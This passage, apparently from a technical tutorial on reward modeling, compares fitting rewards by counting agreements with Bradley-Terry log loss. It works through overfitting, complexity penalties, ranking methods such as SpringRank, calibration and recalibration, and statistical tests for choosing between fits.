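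Counting had its largest advantage when the likelihood was wrong, but part of that advantage came from missing features. Chen and Lee repeated these simulations with squares, cubes and products of the two relevant variables among the candidates. With 10 candidates, the logistic lasso rose from 67.3% to 70.1%, close to the 71.8% that counting reached with the same features. With 60 candidates, the lasso reached only 61.6%, compared with 69.6% for counting.

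These tests favored counting because the researchers gave it the sign of one relevant feature and limited it to three additional features, which suited simulations where only one more was relevant. If many features each had a small effect, that limit would exclude most of them. In the two settings with more candidates than training choices, the solver stopped once it had proved that the count was within five percentage points of the best, so those fits may not have reached the best count.

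Overfitting is easiest to see within the counting method itself. With constant noise and 10 candidates, Chen and Lee found the exact best count for one, two and three additional features:

| Additional features allowed | Agreement in training | Agreement with new choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 89.8% |

All three fits matched more of the training data than the true rule did, so they must have matched some noise. Each extra feature improved the training count and made predictions of new choices slightly worse. With varying noise, the predictions worsened more. Agreement in training rose from 83.4% to 89.4%, while agreement with new choices fell from 72.4% to 69.6%.

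Chen and Lee found a similar pattern in the 842 Washington commutes from the section on computing the fit. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The simplest rule used only travel cost and the number of cars in the household. Allowing five features besides cost instead of one raised training accuracy from 89.9% to 91.3% but lowered test accuracy from 90.3% to 89.3%. The solver again stopped early, this time within about five points of the best count. Chen and Lee did not compare these fits with a likelihood fit.

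### Penalizing a fit for how well it matches noise

Limiting the number of features is one way to control overfitting. *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (Su, 2020) studies several others for maximum utility estimation, a generalization of counting in which each kind of mistake can have its own penalty. When all mistakes have the same penalty, maximizing utility is the same as maximizing the agreement count.

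One of Su's penalties, the Rademacher complexity, measures directly how easily a class of rules can fit noise:

1. Replace the real labels with coin flips.
2. Find the rule in the class that best matches them.
3. Repeat this several times and average the results.
4. Subtract twice the average excess over 50% from the best training agreement on the real labels.

For example, if a class can match 80% of the real labels and 58% of coin flips, its penalized score is 80 − 2 × 8 = 64%. A simpler class that matches 76% of the real labels and 53% of coin flips scores 70%, so the method would choose it.

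Su's simulations compared linear, quadratic and cubic rules, with 500 datasets for each setting. The table uses a score on which 100% is the utility of the best possible rule. In the first two settings, where all mistakes cost the same, random guessing scores zero:

| Setting | Method | 500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model correct | Cubic, log loss | 93.9 | 97.2 |
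| Logistic model correct | Cubic, counting | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| Logistic model correct | Counting with Rademacher penalty | 66.9 | 72.2 |
| Logistic model too simple | Linear, log loss | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| Logistic model too simple | Linear, counting | 51.1 | 54.9 |
| Wrong link, unequal costs | Cubic, log loss | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Wrong link, unequal costs | Cubic, maximum utility | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| Wrong link, unequal costs | Maximum utility with Rademacher penalty | 69.5 | 72.0 |

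The log loss did far better than counting when the logistic model was correct. Counting did better when both methods fitted a straight line to the same data. A straight line cannot follow the true probability in these data, which crosses one half three times. Doubling the data improved the maximum utility fits in every setting, but it improved the log loss fits only when their model was correct.

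The complexity penalty made much less difference than the choice of criterion. It changed the scores in the table by between −0.3 and +2.3 points, while the cubic log-loss fit led counting by 27 points when its model was correct. Most of counting's deficit in that setting therefore did not come from choosing too complex a class. Some of it comes from ignoring how strongly the features favor each outcome, and some may come from the optimizer, because Su used simulated annealing, a random search that is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

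The last setting was also harder for the log loss than ordinary comparisons would be. It penalized false positives three times as heavily as false negatives, so the best rule predicts a positive outcome only when its probability is above 75%. The fitted model therefore had to identify correctly where the probability crosses 75%, rather than just where it crosses 50%, which is all that comparisons require.

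A penalty can also be too strong. Su tested one based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. This penalty has to work for any distribution of the data, so it is made large enough for the worst case. With the wrong link, it chose the linear class in at least 99.8% of the simulated datasets, although only the cubic class contained the best possible rule.

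### Exact classifiers on real data

He and Little's exact linear classifier fitted the training data better than three standard methods (see the section on computing the fit). In five-fold cross-validation, it also had higher test accuracy on most of the datasets, and the improvement tended to appear where its training lead was large. He and Little conclude that the best training fit does not necessarily overfit.

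The datasets had at most six features, so a linear rule had little freedom to fit noise. The result is consistent with the coin-flip calculation, but we can't infer from it what would happen with hundreds of features.

He and Little also offer a theoretical argument. With high probability, a linear classifier's error on new data is at most its training error plus a term of order

√(ln(N/(D + 1)) / (N/(D + 1)))

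The second term is the same for every linear classifier, so the one with the lowest training error has the lowest guaranteed limit on its error. Its actual error may still be higher than that of the log-loss fit, whose error may be well below its own limit, particularly when the logistic model is correct. Su's simulations include such a case.

### Tests on rankings

Items without features need a different test, because a reward fitted to comparisons can't score an item that appears in none of them. Researchers hide some of the pairs and predict their results from the remaining ones. De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017) did this for SpringRank, the Bradley-Terry model and several other ranking methods in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*.

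SpringRank treats each comparison as a spring that is at rest when the winner's reward is exactly 1 higher than the loser's. It chooses the rewards that minimize the total energy of the springs, which gives each comparison the loss

(d − 1)² / 2

Gaps that are too large therefore add to the loss, as negative gaps do. A gap of 5 adds as much to the loss as a gap of −3. The method predicts new results by putting the gaps through a logistic curve whose steepness it fits separately.

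The researchers used data on university hiring, social support in two Indian villages, dominance among parakeets, and college basketball. In the hiring data, for example, a university ranks above another that employs its graduates. They repeatedly trained on 80% of the pairs and predicted the rest. The table shows how often SpringRank did at least as well as Bradley-Terry on two measures. Accuracy here means how closely the predicted probabilities matched the share of wins in each pair, and likelihood is the probability that the model gave to the actual results:

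| Data | SpringRank at least as accurate | SpringRank likelihood at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science hiring | 100% of tests | 100% of tests |
| History hiring | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Business hiring | 66.8% | 39.2% |
| Village support, Alakāpuram | 99.2% | 100% |
| Village support, Tenpaṭṭi | 88.8% | 100% |
| Women's basketball | 94.4% | 69.1% |
| Men's basketball | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| Parakeets, first group | 71.2% | 41.2% |
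| Parakeets, second group | 62.0% | 47.6% |

SpringRank beat Bradley-Terry on accuracy in all nine rows and on likelihood in six. These results are evidence against an almost unregularized Bradley-Terry fit, but weaker evidence against the model itself. The researchers regularized Bradley-Terry only when an item had no wins, by giving it a millionth of a win. That item's reward could still be extremely far below the others, which leads to overconfident predictions. SpringRank's squared loss prevents such large gaps. The researchers also chose SpringRank's steepness separately for each measure.

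In basketball, Bradley-Terry did better at predicting winners than probabilities. De Bacco and colleagues suggest that it is better at ordering teams than at determining the distances between them.

They also tested minimum violations ranking, which searches for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons and therefore has the highest agreement count. SpringRank often predicted hidden results more accurately than it did. Among the methods that produce only an order, SyncRank predicted best, so minimizing violations in training did not give the best predictions. But they used a local search for the minimum violations ranking and did not prove that any order it found had the fewest possible violations.

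In the three hiring networks, SpringRank and the minimum violations ranking had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. When two rankings are this similar, the choice of criterion can change the predicted winner in only a few pairs, mostly of universities with similar ranks.

A ranking can agree with most of the data even when there is little evidence of a real hierarchy. In a dataset of 23 dominance interactions among 20 Asian elephants, SpringRank's order contradicts only two interactions, and the minimum violations ranking also contradicts just a few. To test whether such a hierarchy could arise by chance, De Bacco and colleagues randomly reversed interactions while keeping the same pairs, then fitted SpringRank again. About 45% of the randomized datasets fitted at least as well as the real one (p = 0.4466). In all the other real networks they tested, p was below 0.0001.

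The ranking looks so good because there are only 23 interactions among 20 elephants. If the interactions connect all 20, we can choose 19 of them that link the animals without forming a loop, and some order will agree with all 19 whatever their results. Even if every result were a coin flip, the best order would therefore contradict at most 4 of the 23 and agree with more than 80%.

### What this implies for reward models

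None of these experiments fits a reward exactly to comparisons of language model answers. Neural reward models are too large for exact solvers, so tests at that scale must use a smoothed count. The closest evidence comes from SymPO, where the smoothed count scored higher than the log loss with and without added label noise, but that experiment trained the policy directly and did not measure how well a reward predicted new comparisons.

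An exact fit may also not be useful for such a model. A very large network can often match every training label, including the wrong ones, and many settings of its parameters give the same perfect count. Its predictions for new answers therefore depend on how training arrived at one of these settings, including when it stopped and how the developers regularized it. Developers commonly train reward models for only one pass through the data to limit memorization.

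An exact test is possible on a smaller scale. Researchers could describe each answer with a few features, such as its length and its scores for accuracy and politeness, and fit two linear rewards to several hundred human comparisons, one by counting agreements and the other by modeling noise. Testing both rewards on new prompts would show whether the results from simulations and small classification datasets apply to preference data.

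### Conditions that favor each criterion

The log loss does better than counting agreements when data are scarce and its link function is close to correct. It did better in Zhang and Chen's simulations, where the Bradley-Terry model was true, and even more clearly in Su's simulations, where the logistic model was correct.

Counting becomes more attractive when the link is badly wrong and there are many comparisons for each feature. A rough formula gives the point at which it overtakes the log loss. Suppose that a wrong link costs the log loss a fixed share b of agreement, and that counting loses c/n^(2/3) because of limited data. If we ignore the log loss's own sampling error, counting is ahead when

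n > (c/b)^(3/2)

If c were 1, counting would do better beyond 1,000 comparisons with a bias of one percentage point, and beyond about 32,000 with a bias of a tenth of a point. In practice c is unknown, and it grows with the number of features and the amount of label noise.

The effect of label noise on the choice between counting and the log loss therefore depends on the kind of noise. Noise that follows the Bradley-Terry curve favors the log loss, because the model describes that noise correctly. A constant flip rate can bias the log loss, but it also makes the best count harder to identify. High noise in a small dataset is a poor reason to switch to counting, even if the flips do not follow the curve.

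Adding features can favor either counting or the log loss. In Chen and Lee's simulations with varying noise, adding the right nonlinear terms removed most of the log loss's disadvantage when there were 10 candidate features. With 60 candidates and only 50 choices, the lasso could not make good use of them, and a strict limit on the number of features worked better. Chen and Lee did not test the same limit with the log loss, so their results do not separate the effect of counting from the effect of using fewer features.

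## Getting probabilities that can be trusted

Counting agreements ranks answers but doesn't give probabilities, because any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the count unchanged. For example, cubing rewards of 3, 2 and 1 keeps the count the same but raises the top answer's Bradley-Terry chance of beating the second from 73% to almost 100%.

The probabilities from a Bradley-Terry fit are often wrong, but a developer can usually find out why and correct part of the error.

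### Proper and improper scores

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, and a model predicts that it wins with probability q. The expected log loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If the true probability of a win is 0.7, the average log loss from predicting q is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, so the average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), is also proper.

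The smoothed count with K = 1 adds up the probabilities of the recorded choices, so its expected value is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1:

| Prediction | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected smoothed count (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.696 |

Maximizing the smoothed count therefore pushes the predicted probability of each majority choice toward 1, whether people split 70–30 or 99–1. The size of the resulting reward gaps depends on how long training runs and on any limits the developer puts on the weights.

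### Predicted and observed frequencies

A model is calibrated if its predictions match the observed frequencies. For example, among all comparisons where it gives the first answer a 70% chance, the first answer should win 70% of the time. In the thirty comparisons of A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry fit misses on every pair:

| Pair | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 57.6% | 40% |
| A beats C | 77.6% | 60% |
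| B beats C | 82.4% | 100% |

Each prediction is off by 17.6 percentage points. The fit matches every answer's total wins, so an answer's error against one opponent must cancel its error against the other, which makes all the errors the same size. With ten comparisons per pair, a 60% frequency has a standard error of about 15 points, so chance could explain much of the mismatch.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between each bin's average prediction and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. With bins ten percentage points wide, each of the three pairs has its own bin and the ECE is 17.6%. With bins 25 points wide, the last two pairs share a bin in which the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 80%. The ECE then falls to 5.9%, although no prediction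 has changed. It can be low despite large errors because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin.

### How a Bradley-Terry fit loses calibration

One cause is a wrong link function. Suppose annotators answer one comparison in five by flipping a coin and follow the Bradley-Terry model in the rest. No answer can then win more than 90% of the time. Near a gap of zero, the true curve is four fifths as steep as the logistic one, so a linear reward fitted mostly to close pairs learns gaps four fifths of their true size. For a pair with a true gap of 5, it predicts that the better answer wins 98.2% of the time, but the true rate is 89.5%. A flexible reward could avoid this by fitting each pair's gap separately, but only for pairs with enough comparisons.

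Rewards can also grow without limit. If an item has never lost, raising its reward always increases the likelihood, so there is no best value. Fang and colleagues cite L. R. Ford's 1957 theorem that a finite maximum exists exactly when, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. The thirty comparisons meet this condition because C, which never beat B, beat A four times. If C had lost all twenty of its comparisons, its reward would fall without limit.

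A dataset can fail the test even if every item has both won and lost. Suppose A and B have beaten each other, and so have C and D, but A and B have won every comparison with C and D. The gap between the two groups' fitted rewards then grows without limit. A linear reward has the same problem if some choice of weights gives the winner a higher reward than the loser in at least one comparison and a lower reward in none.

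The resulting predictions of 100% go far beyond the evidence. An item that wins 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of winning ten comparisons in a row, so ten straight wins are weak evidence against a true win probability of, say, 80%.

Large neural networks can become overconfident when they are overtrained. Once a network orders every training pair correctly, it can lower the log loss further only by widening the gaps between rewards. Suppose every gap is 4, a prediction of 98%, but the network orders only 75% of new pairs correctly. Its log loss is 0.018 on the training data and 1.02 on new comparisons, worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50% every time. Measuring accuracy does not reveal this overconfidence, because widening the gaps does not change the order.

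### Penalties and early stopping

A penalty on large rewards guarantees that the fitted rewards are finite. Suppose one item has won all ten of its comparisons with another, and d is the gap between their rewards. Adding d²/2 to the total log loss limits the fitted gap to 1.63, which gives the winner an 84% chance of winning again. Adding one imaginary win for each item instead gives 11/12, or 92%. Both penalties express a prior belief that extreme gaps are unlikely, and the fitted probability depends on the strength of that belief. A developer can choose the strength by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest log loss on comparisons held out from training.

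Penalties differ in what they control. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, uses one penalty that keeps a model's parameters near their starting values and another that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison toward zero. The second penalty fixes the arbitrary zero point but does not limit the gap between the two rewards, since 50 and −50 add up to zero.

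Early stopping limits overtraining. The developer measures log loss on held-out comparisons at regular intervals and keeps the version with the lowest loss. Accuracy is a poor stopping rule because it can stay level while the probabilities get worse.

The best stopping point also depends on the test data. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref. The models were more accurate on held-out MultiPref comparisons after two passes through the data than after three, but they were more accurate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, after three. Most of the gain from the third pass came from detecting off-topic answers.

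### Recalibrating with held-out comparisons

A developer can also correct the probabilities after training. Temperature scaling changes only the overall size of the gaps:

1. Set aside comparisons that played no part in training.
2. Divide every reward gap by the same positive number T, the temperature.
3. Choose the T with the lowest log loss on these comparisons.
4. Check the result on a further set of comparisons.

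For the overtrained network with gaps of 4 and an accuracy of 75%, the best temperature is 3.6. Every prediction becomes 75%, and the log loss on new comparisons falls from 1.02 to 0.56. The order stays the same because the temperature is positive.

If the curve has the wrong shape, a single temperature is not enough. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes both methods for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. For comparisons, isotonic regression works as follows:

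1. List each held-out comparison twice, once in each direction, with its reward gap and result. The two directions of a pair then get probabilities that add up to 100%.
2. Sort the list by gap and group equal gaps together.
3. If a group has a lower win rate than the one before it, merge the two groups and recalculate the win rate. Repeat until the win rates never fall.
4. Use each group's win rate as the probability for gaps in its range.

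Isotonic regression on the Bradley-Terry fit of A, B and C gives A a 60% chance of beating C and B a 100% chance, which match the observed frequencies. (This example uses the training data, which a real application should not do.) The curve gives B only a 50% chance of beating A because the fit ranked B first, and no rising curve can then predict that B usually loses to A. The 100% comes from only ten comparisons, which shows why isotonic regression needs more data than temperature scaling.

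### Probabilities for a counted reward

The same procedure works for a reward fitted by counting agreements. Any rewards in the order A, B, C have the best possible count for the thirty comparisons. Isotonic regression on two such sets of rewards gives different probabilities:

| Rewards of A, B and C | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.580 |
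| 1.1, 1, 0 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 0.558 |
| Observed | 60% | 60% | 100% | |

With evenly spaced rewards, the curve is flat and reproduces the constant-flip model, in which every label has a 27% chance of being wrong. Moving B closer to A improves the probabilities and brings the log loss slightly below the Bradley-Terry fit's 0.560. But both spacings agree with the same number of labels, so counting agreements cannot distinguish between them, and fitting a curve afterward cannot recover the distances between rewards. No spacing can produce the observed frequencies, because they violate strong stochastic transitivity.

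Recalibrated probabilities may also fail to match any Bradley-Terry reward. In the second row, 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41 and 80% to a gap of 1.39. If A is 0.41 above B and B is 1.39 above C, A should be 1.79 above C, but the curve gives only 1.39. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it multiplies every gap by the same number.

A single curve corrects only average errors, so groups of comparisons can still have errors in opposite directions. If a model predicts 60% for two equally common kinds of prompt and the true rates are 90% and 30%, it is calibrated overall but badly wrong on both. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) addresses one version of this problem by learning a separate temperature for each group of annotators with similar values.

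Training on predictions that are calibrated only on average can also lead to the wrong reward. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) argues this about language models used as judges in place of human annotators. If a judge's errors correlate with a feature such as length, they can shift the reward's weight on that feature even though the judge is calibrated on average.

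A curve fitted to comparisons also gives only the probability that one answer beats another. To estimate the probability that a single answer is correct, a developer needs another curve, fitted to answers marked right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends such a calibration step before using rewards to route questions or block unsafe answers.

### What measurements show

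Equally accurate reward models can have gaps of different sizes. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared training on hard labels with training on target probabilities such as 90%. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the softer targets reduced the average gap to between 82% and 90% of its size under hard labels, while accuracy on 22,561 test pairs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Shuffling the same targets among the training pairs alone lowered the average gap from 90% to 82% of its hard-label size.

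*RewardUQ* reports fairly good calibration, with an ECE below 10% for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the original RewardBench. But the researchers considered only training settings with an ECE of at most 5% on validation data, so these models are probably better calibrated than typical ones. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. The researchers suspect that overconfidence in larger models explains why their combined score for accuracy and uncertainty improved less and less with size.

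Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested Bradley-Terry reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each question they used has four answers, one of them correct. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, gives the probability that an answer is the best of the four:

P(answer i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

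The researchers compared these probabilities with how often each answer was correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. The relationship was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in mathematics or in following precise instructions can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well there.

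These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, as each reward divided by the sum of all four. With that formula, adding a constant to every reward would change the probabilities, and negative rewards could push them below 0 or above 1. If the researchers' code used that version, the ECE values do not measure the models' calibration. Second, the benchmark tests for correctness, while reward models learn from people who disagree. If people pick the correct answer in 75% of comparisons, a model that predicts 75% is calibrated to human choices but looks underconfident on a benchmark where the correct answer is always labeled the better one.

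Other studies use the name ECE for different measurements. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, this reduced the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter model from 26.7% to 10.6%, and adding labels for good, normal and bad answers reduced it to 5.2%. These figures describe how well the model places answers in the three quality levels, so we can't compare them with the ECE of predicted choices.

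Some reward models overrate the answers of particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compares the language models' win rates implied by a reward model with those implied by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Its correction brought the reward model's win rates closer to the human ones, including for language models not used in the calibration. A single recalibration curve cannot fix this kind of bias, because it treats equal gaps in reward the same way whichever model wrote the answers.

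### Learning the strength of preferences

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, estimates the strength of a preference from extra information, such as how quickly the person answered or how many annotators agreed. It assumes only that a stronger signal means a stronger preference among similar comparisons:

1. Group comparisons for which the signal means the same thing. For response times, this could be all the judgments by one annotator.
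2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, and add an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom.
3. Train the reward so that its gaps make this ranking likely under the Plackett-Luce model.

For two comparisons with gaps d₁ and d₂, where the first preference is stronger, the probability of the ranking is

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

The artificial item adds the 1 in each denominator, since e⁰ = 1. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without strength signals.

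In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry baseline with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, using their agreement as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, averaged over 30 runs, and matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response times did not help on MultiPref, possibly because annotators also had to explain their choices and rate how strong their preferences were. Agreement is more expensive to collect than the other two signals because it requires several judgments per pair.

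Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation to measure whether a reward has learned the sizes of preferences. It is the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted reward gaps. By design, it does not depend on direction or scale, so a reward that reverses every preference, or makes every gap ten times too large, can still score 1. A high score means that the relative distances are right, but the probabilities may still need to be adjusted with a temperature. Computing the correlation exactly requires the true rewards, which are known only in simulations.

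### When the order is enough and when the gaps matter

A counted reward with no recalibration is enough for picking the best of several candidates, provided that it ranks the top candidate correctly.

The gaps matter when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model. Such training usually maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy is then

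π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(r/λ) / Z

where π_ref is the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the starting model produces A, B and C equally often. Three rewards with the same order lead to very different policies:

| Rewards of A, B and C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 20, 10, 0 | Almost 100% | 0.005% | Almost 0% |
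| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

Raising λ to 10 would make the second policy match the first, so an error in the overall scale is easy to fix. No value of λ turns the third policy into the first, because the relative distances differ.

The gaps also matter when training averages rewards over prompts. Suppose a change to the policy improves nine answers out of ten by 1 point and makes the tenth worse by 5. The average reward rises by 0.4, so training encourages the change. A second reward function could rank the old and new answers the same way on every prompt but score the tenth as 20 points worse. The average would then fall by 1.1, and training would discourage the same change.

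The averages can also mislead when two policies answer different prompts, because each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant. The constants cancel if both policies answer the same prompts, but otherwise they can change which policy looks better. Partly for this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, advises against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of value.

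Deciding when to ask a person requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a wrong choice costs $20 and a human check that always finds the better answer costs $2. The system should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%, which corresponds to a gap below 2.2. If overtraining has tripled every gap, a pair with a true probability of 75% has a gap of 3.3 and a predicted probability of 96%. The system then skips the $2 check, even though the expected loss without it is $5.

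A predicted probability of 50%, even if calibrated, doesn't show whether another human label would be useful. People may be evenly split, in which case another label adds little, or the model may have been trained on too few similar answers. *RewardUQ* separates these cases by giving each reward a range as well as a value, for example by training several reward models and measuring how much they differ. A wide range suggests that another label would be useful.

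### Does a reward only need the right order?

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly, a property they call order consistency. Since a reward is meant to find better answers, any increasing transformation of the true reward should work, and estimating probabilities is unnecessary and possibly harder than ranking.

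They support this with a theorem that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels will also mostly agree with the true order. The theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of new labels. If annotators reverse a quarter of the labels at random, no model can exceed 75%, so the theorem does not apply. But counting does not need it, because Manski's condition is enough for counting to find the correct order.

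An ordinary classifier can replace Bradley-Terry. Each comparison becomes two training examples, with the winning answer labeled 1 and the losing answer labeled 0, and the classifier learns to predict the label from one answer at a time. The reward is the predicted log-odds of winning. Any standard classifier will work, including decision trees.

This method does not maximize the agreement count. In the thirty comparisons, A won 12 of its 20, B won 14 and C won 4, so a flexible classifier gives them rewards of 0.41, 0.85 and −1.39. B comes first, as it does under Bradley-Terry, because both methods rank by total wins here. But the gaps between the classifier's rewards are larger. If they are read as Bradley-Terry gaps, A has an 86% chance of beating C, compared with 78% in the Bradley-Terry fit, while A won 60% of their actual comparisons. The classifier also does not account for the strength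 of each answer's opponents, so a mediocre answer that has faced only bad ones gets a high reward.

Sun and colleagues tested the methods in more than 12,000 runs, with answers from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model served as the annotator, and between 5% and 38% of its labels were wrong. The researchers used each trained reward to pick the best of 500 answers and measured the improvement with the annotator's own reward. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when there were more errors. At an intermediate noise level, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

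The simulated labels followed a logistic curve, so a wrong link function does not explain the classifiers' advantage. The Bradley-Terry networks may have fitted the noise more closely, but the results do not establish the cause. They do show that a correct probability model does not always give the best ordering from noisy data.

Picking the best of 500 answers depends only on the order of their rewards. The researchers chose this test partly because training a policy for each of the 12,000 setups would have taken too much computation. The experiments therefore support order consistency for selecting answers, but not for training with a KL penalty, averaging over prompts or deciding when to ask a person. In the examples above, rewards with the same order led to different decisions in all three of these cases.

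Sun and colleagues' theory for Bradley-Terry networks also shows why accurate gaps are hard to learn. A small error in a probability p produces an error in the gap that is about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. An error of one percentage point changes the gap by 0.04 when p is 50%, but by about 1 when p is 99%. They therefore recommend comparing answers of similar quality if the aim is to recover the gaps.

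They also compared answers to different prompts, which improved selection, especially when the answers to the same prompt were very similar. These comparisons could also help with averaging, because they put the rewards for different prompts on a common scale. A simulated annotator can make them easily, but a person would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a correct proof, and the experiments did not test how consistently people can do that.

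## Checking a fit and choosing between fits

Anyone with enough comparisons can fit a reward by each criterion and test both on comparisons that neither fit has seen:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping all comparisons for one prompt in the same set.
2. Fit one reward by counting agreements and another by minimizing the log loss. Use the same reward class and features, try equally many settings for each, and choose between settings on the validation set.
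3. Choose a temperature for each reward on the validation set, so that its gaps can serve as probabilities.
4. Measure the agreement and log loss of both fits on the test set.
5. List the test comparisons that the two fits order differently, and read them.
6. Ask several new people to judge those pairs, without showing them the original labels or the rewards.

The split in step 1 keeps memorization from raising a fit's test score. Suppose two people judge the same pair, and each picks the worse answer 25% of the time. If one vote goes into the training set and the other into the test set, a model that has memorized the first will predict the second correctly 62.5% of the time, even if it is useless on new prompts. Pairs that share an answer all belong in the same set. When ranking items without features, we can only hold out pairs.

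It also helps to hold out some annotators. If a reward predicts the choices of annotators in the training data much better than those of held-out annotators, even when both groups judge new prompts, it has probably learned the habits of particular people.

Tuning each criterion with equal effort matters because tuning can improve a fit as much as a better criterion does. De Bacco and colleagues' comparison of SpringRank with an almost unregularized Bradley-Terry fit is uneven, which makes it hard to interpret. Neural networks also need several training runs per criterion, since the random seed alone can change which criterion performs better.

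### The ceiling set by noisy test labels

Test labels contain mistakes too, so even a perfect reward will disagree with some of them. Let a be the share of pairs that a reward orders correctly and e the flip rate. The reward agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)

| True accuracy | 10% of labels flipped | 25% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
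| 80% | 74% | 65% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% | 90% | 75% | 60% |

With a quarter of the labels flipped, a reward that is right on 90% of pairs scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. The flipped labels also shrink the differences between fits by the factor 1 − 2e from the section on wrong labels.

Solving the formula for a gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

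This estimate is too high if the reward makes more errors on the pairs that people also mislabel more often. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels on easy pairs and 40% on hard ones, and the reward ranks all the easy pairs and 80% of the hard ones correctly. If the two kinds are equally common, the true accuracy is 90% and the average flip rate is 25%. The observed accuracy is 73%, rather than the 70% it would be if every pair had the average flip rate, so the formula gives an estimated true accuracy of 96%.

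Collecting more votes per test pair raises the highest score a reward can reach. If each vote has a 25% chance of being flipped, the majority of five votes is wrong about 10% of the time, so a reward with 90% true accuracy scores 82% against the majority, compared with 70% against single votes. More votes do not help in the same way if people disagree because they want different things. On a pair where 60% of people prefer one answer, no reward can agree with more than 60% of individual votes on average, however many votes are collected.

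### A paired test

Suppose the test set has 1,000 comparisons and the two fits order 940 of them the same way. Of the other 60, the counted reward agrees with the labels on 36 and the log-loss reward on 24, so the counted reward is 1.2 percentage points more accurate.

The 940 shared comparisons can't show which fit is better. If the fits were equally good, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 24 would occur 15.5% of the time. That split is not yet evidence of a difference, which at the usual 5% level would require at least 39 to 21.

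The two accuracies come from the same test set, so the standard error of their difference needs a paired calculation, which gives 0.8 percentage points. Treating the test sets as separate would overstate it at about 2 percentage points.

A larger test set is one way to settle the question, but it would be expensive. If the proportions stayed the same, the difference would become significant at about 1,800 comparisons, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 3,000.

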